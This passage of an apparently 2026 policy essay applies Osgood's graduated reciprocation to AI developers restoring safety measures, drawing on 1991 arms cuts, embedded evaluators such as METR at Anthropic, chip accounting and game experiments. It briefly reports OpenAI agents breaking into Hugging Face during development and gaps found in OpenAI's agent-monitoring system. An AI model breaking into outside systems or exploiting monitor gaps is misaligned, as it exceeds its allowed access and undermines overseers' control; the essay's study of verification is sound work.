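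5. **A waits a month before it uses a newly trained model for AI research.** It goes on if B accepts a similar limit and evaluators with access to B's internal records confirm it.
6. **A postpones its next large training run by two weeks.** It considers a longer delay only if B postpones a comparable run and outsiders can confirm that B's chips aren't doing the same work under another name.

B could respond to the filter with a different kind of step, such as tighter checks on who can buy access. A should look for a sacrifice that B could have avoided, and for a larger one at each step.

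The fifth step is probably where a racer would defect. In the first four steps, A gives up computing power, staff time and some sales, but its research continues at full speed. From the fifth, it gives up part of its lead. A could make this step easier by starting with a one-week wait, or by applying the wait only to the research that worries it most. A precedent is the "alignment-evaluation gate" that OpenAI introduced for Astra, a set of tests the model must pass before wider internal use. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes the gate as mandatory. A gate like this delays a well-behaved model only for as long as the tests take, so A would lose less of its lead than with a fixed wait, but a rival has to trust the tests.

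A also has to space the steps months apart, because a patient racer that expects to reach the sixth step quickly will readily match the less demanding ones. With new models released every few months, the full sequence would take at least a year.

A should treat its list of acceptable answers as a guide to its own decisions and keep it out of its announcements. A public list would break Osgood's rule against precise requests, and under American competition law it would be riskier than an open invitation. (A private list has its own danger, because plaintiffs could obtain it in a lawsuit.)

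If B were Anthropic, its written policy would favour reciprocating the lower steps. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could do the same at comparable or lower cost. Cheap, visible filters fit that description well. But Anthropic won't necessarily delay development or deployment to catch up. For its most capable models, it promises delays only when it is clearly ahead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A single rival taking the fifth or sixth step would meet neither condition.

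Protection of model weights is not on the ladder because A should improve it without waiting for B to respond. Stolen weights would hurt A's business as well as the public. Withdrawing the protection because B hadn't responded would harm A more than B.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A developer that isolates its research systems benefits from doing so, because its model is less likely to break into someone else's systems. By contrast, a state that scraps a missile saves some money on upkeep but is otherwise weaker. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, goes further and argues that strong safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption", because people and institutions won't use technology they don't trust. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is easy to believe of a bank or a hospital choosing a supplier.

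Where safeguards do attract customers, A risks less by going first, and B may follow simply to keep up. Neither needs to trust the other. But A might well have restored such a safeguard anyway, so B learns little from it. The method adds most where a safeguard benefits outsiders but inconveniences users, as with a filter that turns away biologists. Some of those users will leave for a less cautious company, which gives A a commercial reason not to restore the safeguard. That is a reason to put misuse filters near the bottom of the ladder, where A can still absorb the loss of customers, and to leave security and internal monitoring out of what A offers B.

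Some loosening of safeguards also can't be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies the way a government can dismantle a missile, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's filters. If B released a dangerous model this way and regretted it a month later, it could restore safeguards only on its next model. Its best response would then be to keep that model's weights private until outsiders had tested it.

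An open release also makes A's filter less useful, and Lehane expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier. If they stay about three months behind, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, a filter gives defenders roughly that much time to prepare for each new level of capability. They can do a good deal in that time, such as repairing software flaws that the new model can find. The filter stays useful as long as A keeps improving its models, because A will always have some capabilities that no open model has reached. But A can't expect the full benefit from a filter it restores late, and neither company should count on a safeguard to still be much use after both have neglected it for a year.

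The largest difference from the nuclear case is how much a side can lose by making a small concession. By the 1960s the United States had so many nuclear weapons that giving up a few would hardly have changed its ability to retaliate, so it could take Osgood's risks with the surplus. A lead in AI has no comparable surplus. A rival's gains may compound, so A can't keep a fixed number of months of its lead in reserve the way a state keeps submarines.

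A third developer makes this worse. If A and B both wait a month, neither gains on the other, but a developer C that was six weeks behind is now two weeks behind and could catch up during a second such wait. Similarly, France's tests in 1960 strained the moratorium on nuclear testing, although France was far weaker than either superpower.

These differences mostly help the initiator in the first four steps, because AI safeguards need few resources, are useful on their own and are quick to withdraw. In the last two steps, the differences work against the initiator. A might reasonably take the first four steps alone and insist that both sides take the last two at the same time, perhaps under common rules that also bind C. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards as a starting point for something of this kind. A and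 B would have to negotiate the last two steps, and they would need either a government to set the terms or an exemption from competition law.

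## Checking that a rival has done what it announced

In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents pledged to give up thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty and without any agreed way to check each other. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television a list of cuts that he would make whether or not the Soviet Union responded. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with a list of his own eight days later. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, set out both. These were the main items:

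| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all of them | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove all from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many | Do the same; destroy some |
| Strategic bombers | Take all off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
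| Long-range missiles | Take off alert those due for scrapping under the START treaty; cancel two mobile missile programmes | Take 503 off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads; cancel a small mobile missile |
| Missile submarines | Nothing new | Retire three more, with 48 launchers |

Bush's land-based weapons came to about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. Gorbachev also promised to cut strategic weapons below the START limits and to stop nuclear testing for a year. Bush announced another round on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, followed the next day.

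Bush broke one of Osgood's rules by telling the Soviet Union in detail what he wanted in return. Gorbachev accepted much of what Bush asked for anyway and added to it. A precise request probably sounds less like a demand when the two governments are already on good terms, as these were. They had just worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and had signed START in July.

START had taken about nine years, because negotiators had to agree on what to count, how to count it and who could inspect it. Bush needed to move faster, because Soviet officials had held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup in August, and Washington worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. A unilateral step needed only his own government's consent, and he got that quickly because he mostly chose weapons that few people wanted to keep. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles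 from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". In Moscow, many senior officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The savings may have helped, since a Soviet analysis that October estimated them at about 11 billion roubles.

### What satellites could not count

Each government could watch some of this from space. Satellites can photograph a bomber without its weapons crew standing by, or a submarine with its missile tubes cut open, but they can't count artillery shells in a bunker. Nobody outside Moscow knew how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had in 1991, and estimates ran from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. If Russia later had 5,000 left, it could have destroyed anywhere from about 7,000 to almost 17,000.

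In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry objected that the statements of 1991 and 1992 were gestures of goodwill, not obligations, and said that Russia had carried out nearly all of them. Because the two countries had not signed a shared text, they could disagree about what Russia had promised as well as what it had done.

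Gottemoeller (2000), in *Lopsided Arms Control*, recounts a conversation that shows how this happens without anybody lying. A Russian navy man told her that the fleet had taken the warheads off its ships, as promised, but still judged captains by how well their sailors could handle nuclear weapons. The United States had wanted to end the Russian navy's ability to use such weapons and had not succeeded. When Gottemoeller said that the American navy had dropped this training, he answered, "I don't believe you". He could not imagine a navy changing its procedures without a formal agreement.

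The lack of checking also hurt the United States, which had done more than it needed to. It had given up a real capability and got no credit for it from at least one well-informed Russian. An AI developer that really does keep a new model away from its own researchers for a month could also get no credit from its rivals.

Gottemoeller wanted to keep unilateral steps, which she considered a proven way to speed up a stalled process. She proposed that the two sides agree on a common standard for carrying them out, even if neither could formally verify it, and let each other's officers visit ships. They could then add monitoring as the process went on. Bidgood and Revill mention an option that needs no agreement, "demonstrative verification", in which the initiator arranges to show others what it has done.

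### Three seismic stations in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union had tried something like this five years earlier. Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but the Reagan administration said it could not verify a test ban well enough to join him. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a deal with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which was not a government ministry either. By that summer, American university seismologists were setting up the first of three seismic stations in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site.

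A seismometer measures only how the ground shakes and can't reveal how a warhead works, so the Soviet military had less to fear from it than from an inspector walking around the site. The Americans found that the region's hard rock carried vibrations very well, so instruments there could detect small explosions. In 1987 Soviet engineers set off conventional charges of 10 and 20 tonnes so the Americans could calibrate their instruments.

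The stations worked only as long as the host allowed. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. This did little to weaken the monitoring, since everybody knew that a shutdown meant a test. The project also could not prove that the Soviet Union had been honest before the stations arrived. But even before the two governments had agreed on anything, it made it much harder to oppose a test ban on the grounds that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its tests from Soviet soil.

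### What a rival can see of an AI developer

Outside testers are more likely to catch a partly applied filter if they have more accounts. Suppose a developer announces a filter on all its traffic but leaves it off for 5% of accounts, chosen at random. Testers with *n* accounts miss this with probability 0.95^*n*, so 59 accounts give them a 95% chance of finding at least one unfiltered account. But a company cutting corners would instead exempt a few large customers or its own staff, and no number of ordinary accounts would reveal that. Testers also need the developer's permission, because testing the filter can involve asking how to make a weapon, which could get them banned.

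Developers can easily read a rival's published reports but may find them hard to judge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too imprecisely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

The next report, in August, shows what a private version can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the text METR had read in confidence, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators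 in the private text. The public sentence was not false, but it would have given a rival a more reassuring picture than Anthropic itself had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but added that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

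Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally, what it is training, or how well it protects its weights. A theft would show that the protection was poor, but the absence of theft is only weak evidence that the protection is good. If the company published the details of its security, it would help thieves.

### Training runs and missile silos

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers slow down or pause together, and admitted that checking compliance would be very hard. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote, in a passage that Quartz quoted. The chips and electricity used for training also have many other uses. A developer that secretly carried on while the others paused could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. The Council on Foreign Relations highlighted another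 point from the same post, that the inspections and trust behind nuclear treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think AI developers have that long.

Most of the paper's account of verification seems right, but a training run is more like a warhead than a silo. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is about as easy to find as a silo, because it covers a large site and draws as much power as a city. But outsiders can't see what its chips are doing. Similarly, in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union could find each other's ships but not the warheads inside, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev accepted that they could not count the warheads.

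The claim about incentives also depends on what a company has promised. A rival that secretly trained through a year-long pause could win the race, but one that secretly trained through a two-week delay would gain only two weeks. It would also have to keep hundreds of engineers quiet, any of whom could go to a journalist. The small reward for cheating is another reason for Osgood's small steps.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how reliable a check has to be. In the earlier example of a broken promise, the gain from cheating was 10 and the reputational loss from exposure was 30, so honesty was the better choice when the chance of exposure was above one third. An inspector who catches half of all cheats is good enough for that step. If a larger step raised the gain to 25, with the same reputational loss, the chance of exposure would have to be above five sixths. Checks therefore have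 to improve as the steps grow, and one that is adequate for a filter may be too weak for a training run.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The usual alternative is to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that such tests come too late and cover too little. A model may do harm long before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester with access only to the model can't examine them.

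METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, illustrates the older kind of access. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and could see its reasoning. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This was enough for a preliminary judgement of the model's abilities, but it would not have let a tester confirm that Anthropic was keeping the model away from its own researchers.

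In the September essay calling for a joint slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by October six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic and could use its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. The evaluators should hold no equity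 in the company and not depend on it for money.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest trial so far began in August, before that announcement, when METR set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR also received internal data that no rival could get from outside. Its list of that data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included figures on each main stage of training, the computing power that went into it, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

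METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

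Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not most of what persuaded METR. The terms of the visit let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions.

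Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, but it is awkward for graduated reciprocation, because other developers are the ones a check has to convince. Competitors will never get the full version, though the public and the government could in principle see more. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

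METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This gap matters more here than the redactions, because an evaluator would need much the same data to confirm that a developer has postponed a training run. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the company that had gone furthest in opening itself up decided not to go on providing that data. METR could at least report the withdrawal, just as the American seismologists could report that their instruments were off, and a rival should treat a withdrawn check as a failed one.

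### Can a rival trust the evaluator?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR "is not capable of being a meaningful check on Anthropic" because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no power there that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the autumn assessment. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

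The comparison with bank supervisors is too flattering to evaluators, because a supervisor has legal authority and a bank can't end the visit. Gyges is right that six guests are not much use for stopping a developer that has decided to do something dangerous. But an evaluator in Osgood's scheme only has to establish whether a company did one thing it said it would do, and then be free to say yes or no.

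METR's record gives some reason to think it would say no. It rejected the argument of one Anthropic risk report, thought when reviewing another that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold, and publicly complained about the redactions in its own report. Its closeness to Anthropic is more of a problem for a rival than for the public, since OpenAI may wonder whether METR's staff give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. The obvious remedy is for the same evaluator to work inside both companies, so that each has the same reasons for confidence and complaint. METR's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments makes this more plausible. However, an evaluator inside two rivals would know the secrets of both, and each would want strict limits on which staff could move between them.

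Giving outside evaluators access to a company also doesn't guarantee that they will check its later repairs. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found some. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the gaps that affected its working systems, and that METR has not verified the repairs. OpenAI may well have done everything it said, but its rivals have only its own statement to rely on.

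### Asking for one fact

Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment supported an estimate that could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A rival needs far less information to know whether developer A waited a month before using a new model for research. An evaluator inside A could look up when training ended, when the first research job called the model, and whether anybody had an exemption. The evaluator could then publish only that A waited, that A did not wait, or that the records didn't settle it, which would reveal very little else about A. A would agree beforehand that it could redact the records but not the answer.

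Nobody seems to have published such a certificate for an AI developer. It would extend what METR did in November, when it freely published its main conclusions and withheld the evidence. The evaluator would still have to find the relevant records itself, because if A chose which logs to show, a dishonest A could run the forbidden work on machines that appear in none of them.

A delay to a training run is harder to certify. Researchers have proposed ways to verify how a company uses its chips. In a scheme the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, and inspectors would later check that these copies fit the company's declared training history. Most such proposals are meant for treaties between states that expect each other to cheat, but an evaluator could probably confirm a two-week delay from accounts alone.

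Suppose A has 100,000 chips, and its next large run needs 50,000 of them for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. If A secretly worked on the run through the two weeks of its announced delay, it would use 16.8 million chip-hours, almost 16% of the total. Suppose also that the evaluator can account for 98% of A's chips. The other 2,000 could supply at most 0.7 million chip-hours in those two weeks, less than 1% of the run. The evaluator doesn't need a perfect count, because cheating on a scale that matters would take more chips than the ones it can't account for.

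The method may fail because these accounts have to show what the chips did as well as how many were busy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, so on a power meter or in a simple job log this training can look much like serving customers. An evaluator would have to inspect the jobs themselves, which are among the things a developer least wants to show anyone.

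### Which steps a rival can confirm

For the six steps that developer A might take, the position at the end of 2026 is roughly this:

| Step | Who can confirm it now | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results and a risk report | Any reader; a reviewer with the private text can judge its fairness | That A has listed every safeguard it dropped |
| Restore the misuse filter | Independent testers with accounts | That A exempts no large customers or staff |
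| Admit outside evaluators for four weeks | The evaluators | That A showed them its most capable model |
| Release first to vetted customers | Customers with and without access | That no favoured partner got in early |
| Wait a month before using a model for AI research | Evaluators inside A who can read its usage records | Everything, if A has no such evaluators |
| Postpone a training run by two weeks | Nobody, unless A opens its computing accounts | What the chips were doing, and whether the run was due |

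A rival can therefore respond to the first four steps using evidence it can mostly get today. Embedded evaluators could check the fifth, provided they are allowed to publish the answer. Anthropic has such evaluators, but B would need them too before A could safely believe that B had waited a month.

For the sixth step, postponing a large training run from 1 March to 15 March, even complete records of A's chips could show only that no large run began before 15 March, not that A had ever meant to begin one on 1 March. To settle that, A could give its evaluators its training calendar every quarter, long before it decided to postpone anything, so that they could later confirm the run had been scheduled.

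## What makes a rival reciprocate in experiments

Even if outside evaluators confirm that developer A has restored a filter, developer B can ignore the step. In the 1960s psychologists began to test what makes people reciprocate a conciliatory step. In the usual experiment, a volunteer, often a student, plays many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose strategy the experimenters set in advance. They vary the strategy to see whether the volunteer cooperates more.

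### Generosity with and without an explanation

Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University did much of this work. In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, he concluded that earlier experiments supported the separate steps of Osgood's method. For *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), he had 96 people play 30 rounds each against an opponent. In the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time, so the volunteers could infer little about its intentions. In the next ten, it either continued this way or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. It cooperated in all of the last ten.

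This design can show whether the package works but not why, because the GRIT opponent both explained its plan and followed a different one. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, used stronger comparisons with 87 volunteers:

| Rounds | GRIT group | Tit-for-tat group | Unconditional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Opponent cooperates half the time | Same | Same |
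| 11–20 | Opponent follows GRIT | Opponent copies the volunteer's last move | Opponent always cooperates |
| 21–30 | Opponent always cooperates | Same | Same |

The volunteers responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Unconditional cooperation did not work, although nothing could be more generous.

The two-developer prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs from 1 to 4, helps explain this. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a volunteer gains a point in every round by defecting, with no later penalty. Against tit-for-tat, a volunteer who cooperates loses one point now but gains two in the next round, so a volunteer who had worked out the opponent's rule would cooperate nearly every time. But the volunteers had only ten rounds to work it out. GRIT's advantage over tit-for-tat here may come largely from the initiator telling the other player what it is doing.

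AI developers would have even more trouble inferring a rule from a rival's behaviour. If the rival releases three or four major models a year, ten rounds take about three years.

Lindskold and colleagues had also sorted the volunteers into cooperators and competitors, and GRIT worked on both. This is only partial evidence that it would work on racers, because the competitors were not quite racers in the sense used here. Compared with the cooperators, they thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful, so some may have defected because they expected the other player to. Such a person is closer to a conditional cooperator with little trust, and a credible announcement might change their mind. Others probably did like winning, since the competitors also rated themselves as more competitive. In the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated, the competitors cooperated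 somewhat less than the cooperators did.

The experiment was small, with 29 volunteers per strategy if they were spread evenly. With groups of that size, a difference between two strategies would need to be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. The experiment may therefore have missed a modest effect of tit-for-tat.

### Where tit-for-tat does better

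In 1968 Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick compared a conciliatory opponent with one that matched the volunteer's moves, each with and without announcing its moves in advance. Testing all four combinations allows an experimenter to separate the effect of generosity from the effect of announcing it.

Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, used a similar design, in which 40 men and 40 women played a game described as an arms race. They chose among six levels in each round, so they could disarm a little or a lot. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew more than any of the other three combinations of strategy and communication. Communication also made volunteers less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

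However, volunteers took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often than of the tit-for-tat one. Betz thought the method might need changes to prevent this. One such change, adding some tit-for-tat, gave no advantage when 120 people played a six-choice game against either standard GRIT or the mixture. Perhaps standard GRIT already contains enough retaliation, or perhaps the goodwill lost through more retaliation offsets the exploitation it prevents.

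A strategy can be exploited more and still be the better choice. In the two-developer game, a tit-for-tat player never falls more than 3 points behind its opponent, while an initiator that stays strict for ten rounds against a loose rival falls 30 points behind. But if both developers start out loose, tit-for-tat keeps them there, and each gets 2 points per round. An initiator that stays strict gets 3 points when its rival is strict and 1 when it isn't, so it averages more than 2 as long as the rival is strict in over half the rounds. If the rival is loose in four rounds out of ten, the initiator still averages 2.2 points.

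Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The programs started with no history between them, tit-for-tat cooperated first, and each match in the first tournament lasted 200 moves. Developers that have already loosened their safeguards are more like Lindskold's volunteers after ten rounds, or worse off, because the volunteers' simulated opponent had at least cooperated half the time.

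Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of real states. The laboratory and international evidence both supported reciprocating in general and using unilateral initiatives to break out of locked-in competition. For developers, this would mean using GRIT to restore safeguards and something closer to tit-for-tat to maintain them.

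### How much to retaliate

Osgood's initiator keeps the ability to retaliate, but Osgood gives little guidance on how strongly to retaliate against small defections. In one experiment that tested this directly, volunteers could penalize a simulated opponent, which either did not retaliate or imposed a penalty of 5 points, 20 points, or exactly what it had suffered. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

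At first, volunteers who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had faced 5-point or 20-point retaliation. This advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent kept cooperating even when volunteers exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

A proportionate response seems safer than a disproportionate one, but a developer that can't retaliate doesn't have to abandon the method. The fading matters more. People take an honest promise more seriously when they know the promiser will react to a breach, and they stop believing that when their own breach goes unanswered.

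In Lindskold's 1979 experiment, the GRIT opponent both announced its strategy and carried it out, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from keeping its word. Other parts of the method have the same problem. Betz's design separates communication from the rest of the method, but it doesn't separate the initial statement of intent, the advance notice of each move and the invitation to respond, which may not be equally useful. This matters to a developer whose lawyers want to delete the invitation and keep everything else.

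### What the words might do

One theory of why words help comes from a 2004 arms-race model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström. Most players are conditional cooperators, but a few are racers. A nervous player arms because it might be facing a racer. A slightly calmer player knows that nervous players arm, so it arms too, and the reasoning spreads until everybody arms. The relaxation cascade could start the same way, with developers loosening safeguards in advance because they expect others to.

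In theory, talking can interrupt this reasoning, even though players give up nothing by sending messages and don't have to keep to them. An experiment based on the model found that communication reduced arming, even where theory predicted that both players would arm without it. Such messages therefore have some value when the players are mostly afraid of each other.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) argued that the nuclear arms race was probably closer to a "perceptual dilemma" than to a prisoner's dilemma, because it was caused by the two sides' differing views of what each outcome was worth. If AI developers are also conditional cooperators who mistake each other for racers, experiments with prisoner's dilemma payoffs may underestimate how well GRIT would work between them, because the volunteers had a real incentive to defect in addition to any misunderstanding.

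Players can also communicate through inspections. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) let each player ask to see the other's arms before the decisive move. The other could agree or refuse, and either could launch a surprise attack that ended the game. Pilisuk was interested in how players used inspections to convey their intentions. A developer that invites evaluators in before anyone demands it also tells its rivals something about its intentions, whatever the evaluators find.

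In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) tested two kinds of unilateral gesture, an apology and economic aid, in simulated long-running conflicts over resources or identity. Barkat measured whether people became readier to negotiate, using six indicators that included empathy, distrust, anger and hostile behaviour. In the resource conflict, the apology improved five of the six indicators, and aid did no better. Both gestures helped in the identity conflict.

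The rivalry between AI developers is mostly about resources, so this mildly supports opening the specimen announcement with an admission. But Barkat measured attitudes immediately after a gesture in a simulation. A rival's staff might feel warmer towards the company that made the admission while the rival's management still declined to pay for a filter.

### Three governments over forty years

Real rivals have more to lose than volunteers do. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about forty years. They used event data, for which researchers score each government's public acts towards another, as reported in the news, from hostile to friendly. Their statistical model estimates how far each government's behaviour depends on its own recent behaviour and on what the other two have just done.

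In a later analysis, the two political scientists found that all three governments followed a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. Routine means that a government mostly continues what it was already doing, which matters for GRIT because it delays the response.

For example, suppose that a rival's cooperation each month is 0.7 times its own cooperation the month before plus 0.2 times the initiator's. These numbers are invented. The initiator takes a step of size 1, either for one month or permanently, and the rival responds as follows:

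| Months after the step | Response to a one-month step | Response to a permanent step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

An initiator that checked after a month and gave up would see a response of 0.2 and conclude that the rival hardly cared. If it persisted, the rival would eventually reciprocate about two thirds of its step. This delay is the best argument for Osgood's rule that the initiator should keep taking steps for a considerable time without an answer, and it also favours the specimen's six-month term over a shorter one.

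The example also shows that the initiator has to keep adding steps of its own. If it only responded to the rival after the first step, and each side returned two thirds of what it received, a first step of 1 would lead to 0.67, then 0.44, then 0.30, and the exchange would die out. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) dealt with this harder case of partial reciprocation between great powers, drawing on Goldstein and Freeman's findings for a formal model of American-Chinese relations.

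Event data have weaknesses that no statistical method fully removes. A warm speech may score nearly as high as a real concession. Two governments preparing for the same summit may both become friendlier, and the one that moves second will seem to be reciprocating. Still, the study's three governments had armies, factions and domestic enemies, and they did respond to one another. The study is therefore more relevant to companies than another experiment with students would be.

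The study also found complicated and uneven links between the three relationships, so what happened between Washington and Moscow could affect how either dealt with Beijing. Studying only two of the countries would not have revealed these links.

### From students to companies

Yoder and Haynes considered whether results from students apply to policymakers. If students understand such games less well than policymakers do, they should depart from the theory more often, which would tend to hide the predicted effects. Since the effects appeared anyway, their direction is probably right. Their size is less certain, because experienced officials might be less prone to needless suspicion.

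Practice didn't make the students less suspicious, though. They each played between 24 and 43 games, and their behaviour changed little from the early games to the late ones. Their suspicion cost them money. With a two-thirds chance of a good partner and a first round 0.6 times as large as the second, conditional cooperators could expect to earn 65 cents by defecting in the first round and 91 cents by not defecting. But these players couldn't send each other messages. The experiments by Lindskold and Betz suggest that an explanation would have helped, so the low cooperation rates may underestimate how often a rival would cooperate with an initiator that makes its announcements properly.

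A company is also a group, and groups usually compete harder than individuals do in prisoner's dilemmas, a pattern the psychologist Chester Insko and his colleagues studied for decades. Members of a group can encourage one another's greed, and they expect other groups to be hostile. A safety team that wants to reciprocate a rival's step has to persuade executives, who answer to a board, which answers to investors, and any of them can object that the rival is bluffing.

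The stakes differ even more between the experiments and AI development. No volunteer lost a career by cooperating too many times or could win so much in one round that later rounds stopped mattering, as a developer might with a model that gave it a decisive lead. The laboratory evidence is therefore a better guide to the first steps, such as risk reports and filters, than to delays in training.

The initiator in the GRIT experiments also differed from a real one, because the experimenters planned its strategy and it persisted through exploitation for as long as the plan required. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to a patient initiator, not whether a real one would stay patient. By Etzioni's account, Kennedy's government slowed its initiatives in 1963 while the Soviet Union was still responding. A chief executive who had taken three unanswered steps would face similar pressure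 from colleagues who had opposed the first.

AI agents may increasingly advise on such decisions or carry them out, so their behavior in these games matters too. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was unusually unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After a single defection by the other player, it defected in every later round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models may behave quite differently. But a developer that relied on such an agent to interpret its rivals would have great trouble getting out of a relaxation cascade, because the agent would treat a rival's earlier loosening of safeguards as decisive.

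Most of the experiments also had only two players, whereas a frontier developer has several rivals. If each of three rivals had a 70% chance of reciprocating, and they decided independently, all three would do so only 34% of the time. In practice their decisions would be linked. A second rival might reciprocate more readily once the first had, or it might wait because the initiator and the first rival had already reduced the risk and left it with more to gain by keeping its own safeguards loose.

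## Whether AI developers have matched one another's safety steps

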